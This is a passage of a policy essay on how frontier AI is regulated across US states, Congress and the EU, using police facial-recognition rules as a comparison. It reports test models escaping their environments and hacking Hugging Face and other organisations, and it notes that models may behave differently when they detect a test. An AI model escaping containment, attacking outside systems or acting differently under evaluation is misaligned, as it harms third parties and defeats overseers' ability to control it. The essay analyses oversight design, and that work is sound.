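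The 2026 drafts would impose federal duties in exchange for preempting state laws. In June a Republican, Jay Obernolte, and a Democrat, Lori Trahan, proposed to bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). Their bill would also require twice-yearly audits of the leading developers. Unions and consumer advocates objected, and House Democrats rejected the bill within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

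In September, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The draft had not become law by early December. By October, companies were starting to adopt Trump's self-regulatory framework (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

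### A hack that started no clock

In July 2026 two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar escapes. Anthropic's model had attacked three outside organisations.

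These escapes did not trigger California's reporting law, The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported, and OpenAI disclosed its own incident voluntarily. SB 53 recognises only four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result
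- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model and a person dies or suffers injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A hack that injures nobody and costs less than $1 billion can qualify only under the fourth heading. The state said the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold, Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of his earlier, broader bill was a mistake.

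The deadlines would start to run in a more serious case. Suppose that in March 2028 an agent escapes from a test and disables a hospital's computers, and a patient is injured. The developer finds out on 10 March and concludes on 14 March that this was a critical safety incident. Suppose also that all three states define that term as California does.

| Jurisdiction | Who receives the report | Deadline |
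|---|---|---|
| Illinois | State officials | 13 March |
| New York | Department of Financial Services | 17 March |
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 25 March |
| EU | AI Office, if the reporting duty covers a model still in testing | Without undue delay |

If patients were still in imminent danger, the California law would also require the developer to alert the police or another suitable authority by 11 March. The Illinois date relies on a summary by the website anintent. The New York date follows from the governor's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Under the memo, the deadline runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, so a developer that took another week to decide would have another week to report. Maryland's and Detroit's figures for facial recognition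 leads are hard to compare for the same reason, since each place counts from a different decision by an investigator.

California requires the report to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The law exempts reports from public records requests and does not require the developer to notify the hospital. Officials may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", a list that does not mention foreign regulators and may not include other states' agencies. From 2027 the public will get an anonymous, aggregated annual summary.

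AI developers do not have to report near misses to anyone, and these seem to be common. When California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, it alleged that company officials had admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The state also accused OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected.

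The state brought the case under its general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. It wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible, which would come to about $200,000 if a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each. The general law let the attorney general demand information in a way that SB 53 did not. Similarly, Swedish data protection law covered police use of Clearview before the AI Act existed. The penalty would be small for a company of OpenAI's size, but the state is also seeking compensation and an order to change the company's conduct.

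### Where the police comparison breaks down

A dozen frontier AI companies are easier to supervise than thousands of police departments. A regulator could read every company's framework and notice immediately if one was missing, whereas nobody has a full list of the American agencies that use facial recognition. Companies are also separate from the state, so OpenAI cannot repeal SB 53. The police chiefs who tightened the Police National Database's threshold could reverse their own rule, and did so within a month when the forces they led complained.

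AI companies can still lobby against a bill. A California State Assembly analysis from July 2025 describes a draft of SB 53 that required annual outside audits, but the law Newsom signed that September does not include them. OpenAI and business groups opposed the bill during those months, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, and the governor's office helped shape the final amendments. That does not prove that lobbying removed the audits, but it suggests that companies have more influence while legislators are writing a rule than after it takes effect. Police forces, by contrast, mostly gained from being able to change or reinterpret their own rules at any time.

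The harms differ more sharply. False alerts from live cameras are rare, but the Met can count them. A trial to show that one rule halves the rate would need about 48 false alerts under the looser rule and 24 under the stricter one. If each of a dozen AI companies had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, the whole industry would take 400 years on average to produce 48 catastrophes, and such a trial would be unacceptable anyway. Brandeis's argument that one state can experiment "without risk to the rest of the country" does not hold for harms of this kind.

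Counting near misses is more promising. California alleges at least 80 escapes at OpenAI alone, more than the 72 events the trial needs in total, though the escapes would have to occur under two different rules and be counted consistently. Harmless escapes are an imperfect guide to the risk of harmful ones, just as false alerts do not always lead to wrongful stops. But regulators who wait for catastrophes will learn almost nothing until one happens.

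Frontier AI also has much wider spillovers than police facial recognition. West Fargo's choice of software helped to jail a woman in Tennessee, but most effects of a police policy are local. A model tested in California can attack a server on any continent, and the people who rely on that server have no vote in California. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether their incidents affected any organisation based in the EU, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

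Spillovers can work in the public's favour too, because a global company may find it easier to follow the strictest rule everywhere. Anu Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2020) explains why some EU rules spread this way. One condition is that the company cannot cheaply run separate versions of its business for different markets. A published safety framework meets that condition, since a company has little reason to write one for Illinois and a weaker one for Ohio. After Illinois acted, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) called the three state laws a de facto national standard, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reached a similar view. Rules do not spread this way between police forces, so Bedfordshire's stricter rule on children does not lead the Met to adopt it.

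The effect is weaker than the lawyers' phrase implies. A company can publish one framework for everyone but still file confidential reports with only the states that require them. States also adjust. New York, the stricter state, cut its original penalties by 90% before its law took effect, which brought it closer to a looser one.

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois followed the law's structure before California had published any results they could learn from, just as American cities copied San Francisco's facial recognition ban. Similar definitions would let officials compare the incidents that companies report in each state, an advantage that the cities lacked. But if all three states set the reporting threshold too high, none of them will receive any reports.

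### Choosing where, how and when a rule applies

A company that wanted looser rules could train its models somewhere else, keep them for internal use or delay their release.

A company gains little by moving its training to another jurisdiction. SB 53 defines a developer by how much computing power it uses, regardless of where, and New York's law covers models that operate in the state even if the company built them in Texas. The EU's law also applies to companies abroad when people use a system's output within the Union, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). A company would have to give up its customers in these places to escape their rules completely, and few could afford to.

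Keeping a model inside the company is a more effective way to avoid oversight. California requires a public transparency report only when a developer makes a model available to others. For internal use, large developers must send the state a confidential summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they propose. It is less clear whether the EU AI Act covers internal use. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, argues that the Act can apply once a company puts a system into service for its own staff, but says its application to general-purpose models remains uncertain.

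The current dispute is about when the AI Act begins to apply. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the exemption covers OpenAI's incident, because the model was unreleased and the test was internal. Article 55's duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of models already on the market, which leaves no clear channel for telling the AI Office about an escape during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that other lawyers made the same objection when the Commission began asking questions.

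The Commission could reply that both companies already sell other powerful models in the EU and must manage the risks of those. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the escapes could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system outside the laboratory to gather data, which hardly describes an accidental escape. If the escaped agents were doing routine work for employees and not just undergoing tests, the company might already have put them into service, but the Commission would need facts about each run that only the companies hold to show this.

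The Commission seems to have a stronger case for questioning a company's general risk management than for fining it over the escape itself. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the inquiry as a test of whether the Act covers escaped models at all. The AI Office found the documents both companies volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information. As of 6 December it was still assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month or in January.

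The EU ban on live scanning sets a similar boundary for police, since it does not cover officers who film a crowd and search the footage that evening. In each case, whether the rule applies depends on timing that the regulated party largely controls. But neither the OpenAI nor the Anthropic incident is evidence of forum shopping, because nothing public suggests that either company tested a model in a particular place or delayed a release to avoid a rule. Companies tested models before release long before the AI Act existed, just as New Orleans police borrowed searches before their city had a ban. A gap in the law can do as much damage as deliberate avoidance, but it leaves regulators no evasion to punish, so they have to change what the law covers.

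### What the police cases suggest for design

AI developers define danger levels in their own frameworks, so a "high" cybersecurity risk at one may not mean the same at another. Match thresholds from different facial recognition suppliers were not comparable either. Regulators would do better to set limits on results from a common test, such as how often a model escapes a test environment or completes a specified attack.

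The best objection to common tests is that laboratory results may not carry over to real use. Essex's cameras did much worse on the street than their software did in the laboratory, and a language model, unlike a camera, may be able to tell that it is being tested and behave differently. Rare failures are also hard to rule out. An evaluator who sees no escapes in 300 attempts can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 1 in 100. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million attempts without an escape. Common tests would therefore be good at exposing dangerous models but poor at certifying safe ones, so a regulator would also need figures from the companies' own use.

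Those figures are useful only if regulators share them. The data protection regulator learned of the Police National Database's bias more than a year after the police chiefs did. Developers should report escapes and near misses as well as deaths, on one form, to officials who can share the reports with their counterparts elsewhere. Fifteen states have jointly demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They would have less need to do so if they already received the same reports.

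However, companies may report less if they expect every admission to reach several prosecutors, and a detailed description of an escape could help attackers, so California's secrecy provisions respond to real risks. It is probably best to share more among regulators and publish less immediately. Küsters points out that aviation has independent accident investigators who cover test flights as well as certified aircraft. Engineers would have more reason to be candid with an investigator whose findings could not themselves trigger a fine, though victims might reasonably resent this.

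Rules should also apply to results wherever they are produced. Borrowed searches and Project NOLA's alerts let American officers use results that their own cities' rules restricted. For frontier AI, the developer should bear the duties, whichever contractor runs the test and wherever the servers are. The duty to report an escape should depend on what the agent did outside the test environment, not on the legal status of the model inside it.

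Such a rule involves several authorities in the same event. A company trying to contain an agent in the first 72 hours would have to write reports for each of them, and a country could end up regulating laboratories whose staff cannot vote there. A single form accepted by every regulator would reduce the paperwork but would not give those staff a vote. Enforcement should be easier than it was against Clearview, because frontier developers want European customers.

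The better model from police rules is a minimum standard that jurisdictions can exceed. The EU's ban ended live scanning at Prague airport while letting countries be stricter, whereas state laws can stop American cities from going further. SB 53 sets minimum duties for developers but overrides any city or county rule adopted since January 2025 on how they manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, can therefore ban police face searches but cannot require the company to report an AI model's escape. Illinois's audits show the value of letting jurisdictions go further, since they restored a requirement that California had dropped.

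Companies object that letting states exceed a federal minimum recreates the patchwork of state rules and lets one strict state in effect legislate for the whole country. That objection is stronger when state duties conflict than when they only add to each other. If two states required different security designs, complying with both could be impossible, but a company can undergo an Illinois audit without breaking any California rule. Congress could reserve technical requirements for federal law and let states add audit, disclosure and reporting duties.

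None of this produces learning unless one body can compare the results. Only journalists compared the English forces' watchlist rules on children. A body that made such comparisons for frontier AI would need access to models before release, incident reports from every jurisdiction and the right to publish, but it would not need to write the rules.

A single evaluator's main weakness would be dependence. If it tests by agreement, it may hesitate to offend a company that can withdraw the agreement, and an error in its tests could affect everyone who relies on them. The data protection regulator met the police regularly, but those meetings did not alert it to the database's bias, which suggests that access should be compulsory. A second evaluator, perhaps in another country, would help guard against shared mistakes.

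### One national rule or several state rules

The case for one national rule in the United States is stronger for frontier AI than for police searches. Few companies develop frontier AI, few people have the expertise to inspect those companies, and the worst harms would affect every state. Each state also has a reason to leave the expensive work to others, as Rose-Ackerman's model of free-riding predicts, because an audit that Illinois enforces also protects people in Ohio without Ohio paying for it. A federal agency could also use classified information about threats. The European Commission (2025) made a related argument for the AI Act, that different national responses could fragment the EU's market.

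Developers have made this case themselves. During the debate over SB 53, Anthropic said federal rules would be better than a patchwork but that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington", while OpenAI opposed the bill and wanted a national policy. OpenAI changed its position after the hack. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported in August that the company wanted the state to strengthen SB 53. According to the blogger Goryachev, OpenAI called this "reverse federalism", reasoning that state law has to do the regulating while no federal statute exists.

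That reasoning is also the best argument for state rules. The House and Senate drafts have not become law, while three states passed statutes in ten months. California's attorney general was able to sue without waiting for Congress. A single rule can also be wrong everywhere, and the people it protects may not notice when officials weaken it, as happened with the Police National Database. Even if states have not yet learned anything, that does not justify a three-year freeze, which would stop the Illinois audits before their first results and remove one of the few differences between states that anyone could learn from. The House draft's twice-yearly audits would be stricter on paper than those in Illinois, so a good federal law could justify losing the Illinois audits, but not if the freeze took effect before the federal audits were running.

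SB 53 contains a less drastic way to align state and federal rules. California's emergency office can designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's, and a developer that follows it satisfies the state law. New York's new office can also approve federal standards as an alternative, according to the law firm Davis Polk. But SB 53 does not require that reports under the federal rule go to California, so the state could avoid duplicate paperwork and end up with less information. Congress could fix that by requiring reports to be shared with the states.

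*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares AI governance with earlier international regimes. It finds that a central body has more political power, avoids duplicated effort and, if well designed, can deter forum shopping. Such a body can also be slow and brittle, and may have to weaken its rules to get enough countries to join. The paper warns that locking in a poor central institution could be worse than leaving governance fragmented. Its argument concerns treaties, and Congress can compel states in a way that no world body can compel countries. But the warning applies directly to federal preemption, because a federal law that displaces state laws removes the alternatives it could be compared with.

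A federal law could also go further than any of the state laws. The Senate draft would let the government block unsafe models. Congress could also place evaluators inside the laboratories and make developers wait two or three months before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If the leading developers backed such a law, as OpenAI now backs a stricter SB 53, opponents could call it regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself.

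Costly rules can protect established companies from new rivals. The state laws limit this danger by reserving their heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A waiting period would also hold back the company with the strongest model the most, so it would be a poor way to protect a lead. The power to block models is more open to capture by the industry, because a new regulator might depend on the leading laboratories to tell it which models are unsafe. In the police cases, the regulated bodies used their influence to loosen rules rather than to burden competitors. A regulator could better resist both kinds of influence if it employed its own testers, could compel information and published its reasons when it blocked one company's model and allowed another's.
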